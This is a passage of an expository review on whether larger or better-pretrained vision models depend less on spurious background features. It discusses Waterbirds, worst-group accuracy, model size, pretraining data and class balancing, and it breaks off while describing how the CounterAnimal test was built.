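# Whether larger pretrained vision models rely less on spurious features

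## Spurious features, pretrained vision models and how reliance is measured

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "duck". It learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training doesn't restrict it to the part of the picture that the label refers to. If most ducks in the training photographs sit on water, the water predicts the label almost as well as the duck does. A classifier that has learned to detect water will score well on similar photographs but fail on a duck on a lawn. Water is a *spurious feature* in this example because it occurs with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. A *core feature*, such as the shape of the bird, belongs to the labelled thing itself.

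Many classifiers start from a model already trained on a large general dataset, a step called *pretraining*. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Common vision models have from about twenty million to several billion parameters, and pretraining datasets contain from about a million to billions of images. Researchers disagree on whether larger models, or those with more or better pretraining data, rely less on spurious features. They disagree partly because they use "larger" and "rely" to mean several different things.

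Reliance on spurious features has several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by exploiting signals unrelated to the sums. They explain that the problem is easy to miss because test images usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, so a model that uses the wrong cue still gets a high average score.

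### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

A benchmark for reliance on a spurious feature needs images in which that feature points to the wrong label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using an existing dataset of bird photographs that came with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class had the matching background and 5% had the other one.

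The result is Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images. A *group* is the set of images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024). They agree with the original paper, which gives the same total and lists waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations* (Mehta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) prints the same four numbers with the class names swapped, so its 3,498 "waterbirds on water" are landbirds on land.

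Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, which are rare in the training set and have backgrounds associated with the wrong label. A classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water, and "landbird" otherwise, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but wrong on every image in the minority groups. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same classifier would get exactly half of the images right.

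The standard score is *worst-group accuracy* (WGA), the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For a classifier $f$ and groups $g$, each with test images $D_g$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network that was then a common default, on Waterbirds. They used ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over the training images and uses no information about groups. The model reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on the worst group.

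Those two numbers are compatible because Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set. An error rate of 40% in that group would lower the average by about half a percentage point. Mehta and colleagues instead define overall accuracy as accuracy across all images, so average scores from different papers may not be comparable. Worst-group accuracy does not have this problem because a group's size does not affect the accuracy within it.

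The same structure can be written down without any birds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, let the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and gave every input two parts:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I).$$

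The core part is a noisy copy of the label $y$, and the spurious part is a noisy copy of the attribute $a$. In the majority groups $a = y$, so a classifier can succeed with either part. In the minority groups $a = -y$ and the two parts point to opposite labels, so the classifier's score there depends on which part it relies on more.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues also made a benchmark from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair color (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, the group that models typically classify least accurately.

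Researchers still use Waterbirds when they need a dataset with a known bias, although it is quite artificial and old by the standards of the field. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for finding unanticipated associations in models of images and text, is a recent example.

### Four kinds of pretraining

Pretraining produces an *encoder*, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Which images get similar embeddings depends on the pretraining task, and four such tasks recur in the literature.

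The oldest way to pretrain a vision model is to train it to predict human labels. The usual dataset is ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Each image has a single label, so a photograph of a duck on a pond is labeled "duck" and has no label for the pond.

Labelling images by hand is slow, but hashtags can serve as labels instead. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) showed that a model could learn good general features by predicting the hashtags on billions of Instagram images. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) extended this to 3.6 billion images and about 27,000 distinct tags, and released the models as SWAG. If an image has $K$ tags, the training target gives each a weight of $1/K$. The labels are noisy because some tags, such as #cat, usually describe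 the image, but others, such as #repost, do not.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, raises the similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity of the $N^2 - N$ wrong combinations. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's caption from among 32,767 others. Anything in the picture that helps with this is worth encoding, even if it is not the main object.

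The DINO models are trained on images alone. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network with the same architecture. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives large crops of an image, typically more than half of it, while the student also receives small ones, and the student's output on each crop has to match the teacher's output on a different crop. The student has the same target whether a small crop contains the head of a duck or only water.

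*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this approach up to 6.7 billion parameters. Most work on spurious features has used models trained on labels, hashtags or captions, which have been available for longer.

### Three ways to use a pretrained model

Researchers have to adapt a pretrained encoder before it can classify waterbirds, and their choice of method affects what they can learn from a robustness score.

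A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings that a fixed encoder produces for the training images. Mehta and colleagues trained such probes on a range of networks pretrained on ImageNet or on hashtags. A probe can only weight features that the embedding already contains. If an embedding contains both the bird and the background, the probe learns how to weight them from Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird's label in 95% of training images. A good score therefore means that the bird was easy to read from the embedding, which may still contain the background.

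*Fine-tuning* continues training the whole model on the task's own data, which also changes the encoder. The two methods can reach similar average accuracy. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* reports 83.6% on ImageNet for a linear classifier and 84.2% after fine-tuning. Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on minority groups, however. Fine-tuning can teach the model better core features for the task, but it can just as easily teach it the task's spurious ones.

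*Zero-shot classification* uses no training images from the task at all. It needs a model such as CLIP, with a text encoder $\phi_T$ alongside the image encoder $\phi_I$. The researcher writes a short text $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a landbird", and the model picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the embedding of the image:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \cos\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

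The 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set does not affect a zero-shot model, which never trains on that set. Any dependence on background must come from the pretraining data or the wording of the text prompts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Accuracy is lower for both kinds of bird on the unusual background, so the dependence does occur.

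The wording may be a problem, since the word "waterbird" itself names a background. UrbanCars, a benchmark of urban and country cars in composed scenes, raises the same problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes the cars by subtype, such as "sedan" or "pickup", to keep the background out of the text.

### What "larger" and "better" can mean

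A "larger" model can mean one with more parameters. Singh and colleagues, for example, trained three transformers with about 87, 305 and 634 million parameters on the same hashtag images. They fine-tuned the two bigger models at a higher image resolution, so the three differ in more than parameter count.

*Data size*, as distinct from model size, here means the number of images, or image-text pairs, in the pretraining set, not the number a model processes during training. For example, the hashtag dataset has 3.6 billion distinct images, but one pass over it processes about 5 billion because images with rare tags are repeated. The largest model made two passes.

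*Curated data* are web data that someone has filtered or rebalanced before training. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues grouped about 17 billion Instagram images into clusters by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the clusters, which left 1.7 billion images. They then added images that resembled existing research datasets, along with some of those datasets themselves. They trained one model on the raw pool and another on the curated mixture, both on the same shortened schedule. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 84.8% accuracy with the raw data and 87.2% with the curated data. The much smaller dataset gave the more accurate model, which is a reason to consider data quantity and quality separately.

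Model size, training data and architecture tend to change together. DINOv3 has six times as many parameters as its predecessor DINOv2, but it also has new training data and a modified architecture, so a difference between the two models cannot be attributed to size. The 194 public models that Sarridis and colleagues studied range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and from 13 million to 12.8 billion training samples. A simple correlation with size across all of them would mix the effect of size with the effects of these other differences. To isolate the effect of size, they looked for sets of models with the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which a transformer cuts an image), and found eleven such sets.

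### What "relies less" can mean

Most papers report worst-group accuracy, and treat a rise in it as a fall in reliance. The inference is not safe. A model that gets better at telling birds apart in general will improve on every group, including the worst, and the background may matter to it exactly as much as before. The following accuracies are invented to show this:

| Accuracy (%) | Landbirds, land | Landbirds, water | Waterbirds, land | Waterbirds, water | Worst group | Best minus worst |
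|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 90 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Larger model | 98 | 78 | 68 | 88 | 68 | 30 |

The larger model's worst-group accuracy is eight points higher. The gap between the best and worst groups is unchanged, and the wrong background still lowers accuracy by 20 points for either kind of bird. Someone who cares about failures on rare cases should therefore prefer the larger model, but these results are not evidence that it relies less on the background.

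The accuracy gap between groups can shrink without the model improving. A coin toss scores 50% on every group and so has no gap, and a model can narrow its gap by getting worse on the easy groups. The gap also depends on which groups are compared. For zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds, the best and worst groups are 29 points apart, but this compares landbirds with waterbirds, and one kind of bird may be harder to recognize. A fairer comparison is within a single class, where the unusual background lowers accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds.

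Both measures infer reliance from accuracy. A more direct approach is to ask which part of the image produced a given decision. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, do this for CLIP:

1. They group the patches of an image into clusters with similar embeddings, so that the water might form one cluster and the bird another.
2. They block the model's attention to one cluster at a time and record how far the similarity between image and text falls. If the similarity is $s$ normally and $s_k$ without cluster $k$, the importance of the cluster is $s - s_k$.
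3. They compare the resulting map with outlines of the object and the background that a separate segmentation model has drawn.

If the important regions lie mainly in the background and the prediction is wrong, it counts as a *background-driven error*.

Attribution can disagree with accuracy in both directions. In one example, CLIP correctly labels a water ouzel, a stream bird, by relying on the surrounding water. In another, it calls a jaguar a cheetah even though its attention is on the animal. An accuracy score counts the ouzel as a success and might lead someone to attribute the jaguar error to the background. Attribution has weaknesses too. Its results depend on the clustering and the segmentation model, and a count of background-driven errors leaves out correct answers that rely on the background, like the ouzel.

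### Three views

Some researchers hold that scale and good pretraining reduce reliance on spurious features. *From What to How* (2025) supports this view, finding that larger CLIP variants were consistently better at telling images of a class from spurious distractors. Others hold that web-scale models still rely on spurious features, but in new forms. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that every CLIP model lost more than five points on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with common and unusual backgrounds, though it argues that background doesn't fully explain the loss for some of them. Sarridis and colleagues conclude from their 194 models that the size and quality of the training data predict robustness more reliably than parameter count does.

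## The case that larger, better-pretrained models rely less on backgrounds

An early result is evidence against the view that scale reduces reliance on backgrounds. In their 2020 paper on model size, Sagawa and colleagues trained increasingly large models on CelebA and Waterbirds. Average accuracy rose with size, but worst-group accuracy fell. Later experiments on pretrained networks mostly found the opposite. These results are compatible because the researchers enlarged different parts of the model and trained it differently.

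### Why larger models did worse in 2020

Sagawa and colleagues did not use ordinary training. They weighted each image by the inverse of its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups counted equally:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training images in the same group as image $i$. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

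On CelebA, they varied the width of a small convolutional network. The narrowest version reached 74.4% WGA, even though it misclassified some training images. Versions wide enough to fit the whole training set scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of the numbers in its embedding, and trained a linear classifier on those. The best WGA, 73.4%, came with 90 combinations. Classifiers with enough combinations to fit every training image reached at most 57.6%.

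Sagawa and colleagues proposed an explanation based on memorization. A small model can't memorize individual images, so it has to learn a rule that works for every group. Relying on the background would give it a high training loss, because the exceptions are weighted so heavily. A large model can rely on the background and still fit every training image by memorizing the exceptions. It could instead rely on the bird and memorize the images in which the bird is hard to recognize. In their account, training favors whichever solution needs less memorization.

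In their simulation, each of 3,000 training points had 100 core numbers with a noise variance of 100 and 100 spurious numbers with a noise variance of 1. The majority groups held 90% of the points. The average of a point's core numbers is its label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, and a model that follows the core feature has to memorize about 480 points. Noise almost never flips the sign of the spurious average, so a model that follows the spurious feature has to memorize only the 300 minority points. Large models ended up at about 45% WGA, compared with 71.5% for the best small one. When the groups were equal in size, following the spurious feature would have meant memorizing 1,500 points, and large models did better than small ones.

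Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models. Each input has one core number, one spurious number and $N$ noise numbers, which a model can use to memorize individual points. When $N$ is large, training converges to the direction of the smallest weight vector that separates the two classes with a fixed margin. Suppose there are $n$ training points, of which $n_{\min}$ are in the minority groups. Some weight vector $w^{\text{spu}}$ that ignores the core feature, and every weight vector $w^{\text{core}}$ that ignores the spurious one, satisfy

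$$\|w^{\text{spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w^{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where the $\gamma$s are constants and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ sets the size of the noise. The first bound grows with the number of exceptions and the second with the whole training set, so the spurious feature wins if exceptions are rare enough. The large model then gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model without the noise numbers can keep that error below a quarter. The theorem requires at least 99.95% of the training points to be in the majority groups, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the results on real images. The analysis also explains why the group weights stop working: once a model can fit every point, the weighted and unweighted losses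 lead to the same solution.

The harm from size depended on the training data, however. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded images until all groups were equally large, which left 4.6% of the Waterbirds training set, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. In the simulation, large models also stopped doing worse when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one. Good pretraining could have the same effect on photographs by making birds easier to recognize, which would leave fewer images to memorize. The Waterbirds experiment could not test this because every model used the same ResNet-18 encoder.

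### Larger encoders under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, enlarged the encoder itself. They used ordinary training because people often have no group labels. They varied the depth of ResNet (from 18 to 152 layers) and of VGG, an older convolutional network, and the width of other networks. They started some models from pretrained weights and others from random weights, and trained every model until it fit nearly all of the training data.

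On Waterbirds, pretrained networks improved steadily with size, and the worst-group error of ResNet-152 was about 18% lower than that of ResNet-18. Networks trained from scratch got neither better nor worse with size, so extra layers don't help by themselves. A plausible reason pretraining matters is that a larger network learns better features from the pretraining images, which are far more numerous and varied than those in Waterbirds.

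Pham and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random combinations of a fixed embedding, this time with ordinary training. WGA stayed at around 50% once there were more than 1,000 combinations. So enlarging the classifier on a fixed encoder soon stopped helping, while enlarging the pretrained encoder kept helping.

The benefit did not extend to every dataset. On two CelebA tasks, one with hair color and gender and the other with lipstick and earrings, size made no significant difference even for pretrained networks. The language model BERT improved with size on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation is the spurious feature. Pham and colleagues recommended larger pretrained models to anyone without group labels, but found that minimizing the loss of the worst group generally works better than ordinary training when labels are available.

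### Size helps more when the pretraining data are large

Unlike Pham and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues compared pretraining datasets. They trained linear probes on encoders that had learned from ImageNet, from Instagram hashtags, or from hashtags and then ImageNet. In the table, ViT stands for vision transformer, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. RegNetY is a family of convolutional networks.

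| Encoders, smallest to largest | Pretraining data | Linear-probe WGA on Waterbirds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101, 152 | ImageNet | 61.2, 64.8, 69.7, 68.0, 67.1 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 32GF | ImageNet | 64.6, 67.2 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 32GF, 128GF | Hashtags | 80.8, 83.0, 84.4 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 32GF, 128GF | Hashtags, then ImageNet | 83.1, 85.7, 87.4 |
| ViT-B/16, L/16 | ImageNet | 65.3, 66.7 |
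| ViT-B/16, L/16, H/14 | Hashtags | 74.9, 78.9, 82.1 |
| ViT-B/16, L/16, H/14 | Hashtags, then ImageNet | 77.8, 87.1, 90.1 |

Among models trained only on ImageNet, increasing size soon stopped helping. The ResNets peaked at 50 layers, and the seven RegNetY models scored between 62.2% and 67.5% with no clear trend. With hashtag pretraining, every increase in size raised the score, but the change of data raised it more. Pretraining RegNetY-16GF on hashtags instead of ImageNet added 16 points, while moving from that model to the largest RegNetY added less than four.

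The gap between groups also shrank. WGA was 17.8 points below overall accuracy for the ResNet-18 probe and 5.1 points below for the best ViT-H probe. Gaps tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so this is weaker evidence of reduced reliance on backgrounds than it might appear, but the gap would not have shrunk if accuracy had improved equally in every group.

The models differ in more than size and data quantity. Hashtags are a different kind of label from ImageNet's classes. ViT-H also uses smaller patches than ViT-L, and among the ImageNet-pretrained ViTs, going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches added about seven points, while going from base to large added at most two. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L and ViT-H at a higher image resolution than ViT-B, which may account for part of those two models' lead over it.

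The best probe slightly exceeded the 89.2% that Mehta and colleagues list for GroupDRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group. However, the GroupDRO result is for a much smaller network, a ResNet-50, and the probe also needed group labels on the validation images to choose its training settings. Comparisons between papers are also rough, since Mehta and colleagues list 72.6% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary fine-tuning, while the original Waterbirds paper reported 60.0%.

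Fine-tuned models depend on the pretraining data in a similar way. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) and a longer article with the same title (Ghosal and Li, 2023) compare several families of models fine-tuned on Waterbirds after pretraining on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million images by their count. Each cell below gives WGA for three versions of a model, from fewest to most parameters.

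| Model family | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT (1k) and ViT (21k) | 41.8, 46.7, 44.6 | 71.7, 85.5, 89.3 |
| DeiT-III | 65.1, 69.8, 69.6 | 76.2, 80.8, 82.5 |
| Swin | 50.7, 62.5, 61.7 | 78.5, 83.2, 87.5 |
| BiT (convolutional) | 63.5, 64.9, 60.3 | 75.1, 77.5, 80.5 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 63.2, 67.6, 66.1 | 69.6, 74.2, 76.7 |

With ImageNet-21k, all five families improved at each step up in size. With ImageNet-1k, all five improved from the smallest version to the middle one, but none improved from the middle one to the largest. Most of the declines in that last step are about two points or less, so they don't establish that the largest models are worse. DeiT and ViT share an architecture but differ in data augmentation as well as pretraining data, so the first row is the least clean comparison.

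These results also limit the memorization account. Apart from the smallest ViT, every model in the right-hand column classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. But the larger models were also better at classifying exceptions they had never seen. Following the background and memorizing the training exceptions, as the large models of 2020 seemed to do, would not explain that improvement.

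Size also helped on a version of CelebA where the label is gray hair and gender is again the spurious feature. The fine-tuned ViTs' scores rose from 88.6% to 94.1% as model size increased. This differs from the flat trend Pham and colleagues found for blond hair, but the gray-hair task is milder. About 20% of the gray-haired people in its training set are women, while only about 6% of the blond people in the other task are men.

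Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each bird onto both a water background and a land background, and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed. For models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, this consistency rate, from the smallest version to the largest, was 77.6%, 93.3% and 93.9% for ViTs, and 88.9%, 92.2% and 92.9% for BiTs. The ImageNet-1k models they tested all scored between 71% and 81%, with no steady gain from size. Since the bird is identical in both pictures, this is better evidence than WGA that larger pretraining datasets reduce dependence on the background.

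WGA may also exaggerate some of the differences. The largest ViT and the largest BiT are nearly nine points apart in WGA but only one point apart in consistency, so much of the ViT's lead may come from recognizing birds better in general. But the consistency test probably includes birds that the models trained on, because its 11,788 pairs match the total number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets.

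### Whether good features are enough

Ghosal and Li argued that better pretrained features do not fully explain these gains. A linear probe on their ViT-B reached 68.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the fine-tuned model. The probe on ViT-S reached 35.9%, and the one on the smallest ViT misclassified almost all of the worst group. They concluded that the better models also learn more from the minority examples during fine-tuning.

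This seems to conflict with the 90.1% that Mehta and colleagues got from a probe, but their encoder was trained on billions of hashtagged images and then on ImageNet, and it had more than seven times as many parameters as ViT-B. With a hashtag-pretrained ViT-B, their probe scored 77.8%, also well short of Ghosal and Li's fine-tuned model.

Ghosal and Li's ViT probes may also have been poorly fitted. The probe on ViT-S classified only 39.3% of the worst group correctly even on the training images. Either the features were inadequate or the probe needed different training settings. Mehta and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for each encoder. Poor fitting can't explain the BiT results, because the probe on the largest BiT fitted every training image and still reached only 68.3%, compared with 80.5% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore helped encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k,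 but the hashtag probes are evidence that good enough features can make it unnecessary.

Ghosal and Li's claim about minority examples has some direct support. When they cut the Waterbirds training set to a tenth of its size, which left five waterbirds on land, the largest DeiT-III fell from 82.5% to 60.6% WGA but stayed ahead of the smallest, which fell to 54.9%. When they removed only minority images, a BiT model was close to chance with 90% of them gone, while a ViT of similar size declined less. Longer fine-tuning also helped. A ViT's average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes through the data, but its accuracy on minority images rose until about the fiftieth. Better pretraining seems to reduce the number of minority examples a model needs, but the model still needs some.

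*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels. It defines the strong encoder as one that partly separates the core feature from the feature that determines the group. For example, a model that has learned where cows and camels live can use only a few numbers to represent whether a background is typical. The idea that stronger encoders separate these features better fits the results above, but the paper's theorems assume it and so are not evidence for it.

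### Class balancing

The benefit of size also depends on how training handles classes of unequal size. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.71 people with other hair colors for every blond person. A model may do badly on waterbirds on land partly because it has seen few waterbirds of any kind. Class balancing corrects for this and needs only the ordinary labels. LaBonte and colleagues compared three common methods:

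- Subsetting discards images from the larger class until both classes are the same size.
- Upsampling draws images from the smaller class more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on images from the smaller class.

They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the smallest with 3.4 million parameters, and ran similar experiments on text with BERT. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy (WGA) generally improved with model size, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, WGA stayed flat or fell as models grew.

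With both upsampling and upweighting, WGA on CelebA collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on blond men, the minority group within the smaller class. Upsampling draws each of the few images of blond men almost six times as often as an image of someone with another hair color, which makes them easy to memorize. The collapse is partly due to long training. LaBonte and colleagues trained for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA, and well-timed early stopping seems to mitigate the problem.

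Subsetting worked best on CelebA because it keeps every blond man and discards only people from the larger class. It did harm on Waterbirds because the larger class, landbirds, includes a small minority group, landbirds on water. Cutting the class by a factor of 3.31 reduces that group from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture that discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. On Waterbirds, they reduced the class ratio to 2:1 before upsampling and achieved 81.1% WGA, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone.

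They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing made the gain from size much larger. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. ConvNeXt-V2, however, did improve with size on CelebA, so the earlier finding that size makes no difference on that dataset may hold only for some architectures and training methods.

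ConvNeXt-V2 kept improving on both image datasets as it grew well past the size needed to fit every training image, the range in which the models of 2020 did worst. LaBonte and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that the core features in these datasets may be informative enough, relative to the spurious ones, that increasing model size does no harm.

LaBonte and colleagues conclude that scaling helps only with appropriate class balancing, which is too strong as a general rule. Ghosal and Li, like Mehta and colleagues, used ordinary training and still found steady gains from size when the pretraining data were large. LaBonte and colleagues pretrained their image models only on ImageNet-1k, and the other studies also found weak gains from size with that dataset. So balancing may matter most when pretraining is limited.

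### Results for newer encoders

DINOv2, a family of encoders trained on 142 million images without labels, allows a cleaner comparison of model sizes. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained linear probes on four DINOv2 models with the same patch size. Without class balancing or group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.7% for the model with 21 million parameters to 92.8% for the one with 1.1 billion. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy fell from 16 percentage points to five.

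A harder test gave a similar result, except for the largest encoder. In a dataset of cats and dogs, every training cat was indoors and every training dog outdoors, while the test images showed cats outdoors and dogs indoors. The training data contained no exceptions for the probes to learn from, yet WGA rose from 56.0% for the smallest encoder to 79.2% for the second largest, then fell to 76.8% for the largest.

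The main subject of the paper is a method, A², that removes most of the background before classification:

1. A small encoder processes the image and produces an attention map, which gives each patch a weight in the encoder's summary of the image.
2. The method selects the square with the most attention, 64 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224, and enlarges it.
3. A larger encoder turns the enlarged crop into an embedding, and a linear classifier predicts the label from that.

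A² reached 94.4% WGA when DINOv2's smallest model (S) chose the crop and its largest (G) embedded it. A second, smaller crop raised this to 95.3%. Cropping to the central 128 pixels without an attention map gave 94.9%, because most birds in Waterbirds are near the middle of the picture. These scores are therefore good evidence that removing the background helps, but they do little to show that attention is the best way to find the bird.

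| DINOv2 encoder | Parameters | WGA, full image (%) | WGA, crop chosen by S (%) | WGA, crop chosen by the same model (%) | Attention on the bird (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 21 million | 72.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| B | 86 million | 84.0 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 76.4 |
| L | 300 million | 89.3 | 93.1 | 85.2 | 65.0 |
| G | 1.1 billion | 92.8 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 60.8 |

The last column gives the share of attention in the final layer that falls inside a box drawn around the bird.

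Cropping is also a rough test of reliance, since a probe that ignored the background would gain little from losing it. The crops chosen by S raised worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points for S, 6.5 for B, 3.8 for L and 1.6 for G. This suggests that the larger encoders rely less on the background, but they also had fewer errors to correct. The crops removed 28% of worst-group errors for S, 41% for B, 36% for L and 22% for G, so the share did not fall steadily with size.

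Probe scores don't measure everything an embedding contains. When Rammohan and colleagues trained the last layer on group-balanced data, even S reached 90.4%, so its embedding already held most of the information needed to recognize the birds, but ordinary training didn't use it. Enlarging the input image to 518 by 518 pixels also raised S's probe score from 72.7% to 81.6%, so resolution can matter as much as a large change in model size. Some of the highest scores may also be partly due to overlap between Waterbirds and the pretraining images.

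Final-layer attention seems to contradict the trend in accuracy, but it is a poor guide to which parts of the image a prediction depends on. Larger DINOv2 and DINOv3 models direct less of their final-layer attention to the bird. In DINOv3, the share falls from 76.7% in the smallest model to 57.7% in the largest. Larger models are also worse at choosing crops, and G scored lower on its own crops than on the full image. Rammohan and colleagues found that the larger DINOv2 models locate the bird best in an earlier layer. After that, much of their attention moves to registers, extra slots that don't correspond to any part of the picture.

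Ghosal and Li examined attention across all layers of their fine-tuned ViTs. They found that attention in ViT-B concentrated on the bird even when the background was unusual, while attention in the smallest ViT concentrated on the background in such images.

Neither parameter count nor the amount of pretraining data is enough to predict these scores. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs, has almost as many parameters as DINOv2's L model and far more pretraining data. A linear probe on OpenCLIP reached 69.2% WGA on Waterbirds, 20 points below the DINOv2 model. OpenCLIP reached 46.9% when used zero-shot.

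## The case that web-scale models still rely on context

OpenCLIP scores low on Waterbirds even though CLIP models have a reputation for robustness. That reputation comes mainly from CLIP models doing far better than ImageNet-trained models on variants of ImageNet, test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the kind of image. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that this comparison is unfair. Researchers typically built those test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and a model trained on other data can avoid those weaknesses while having others of its own. CLIP's training data may also include some of the test images. Wang and colleagues therefore built CounterAnimal, a test based on the failures of a CLIP model.

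### Building CounterAnimal

1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They discarded photographs with a wrong label, damaged pixels or more than one kind of object, and those in which the animal was small or largely hidden.
3. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, choosing from 14 options such as water, snow, grass, sky and "human" (an insect on someone's hand, for example). They left out photographs that were hard to assign.
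4. They ran one CLIP model zero-shot on what remained. It was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and it had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

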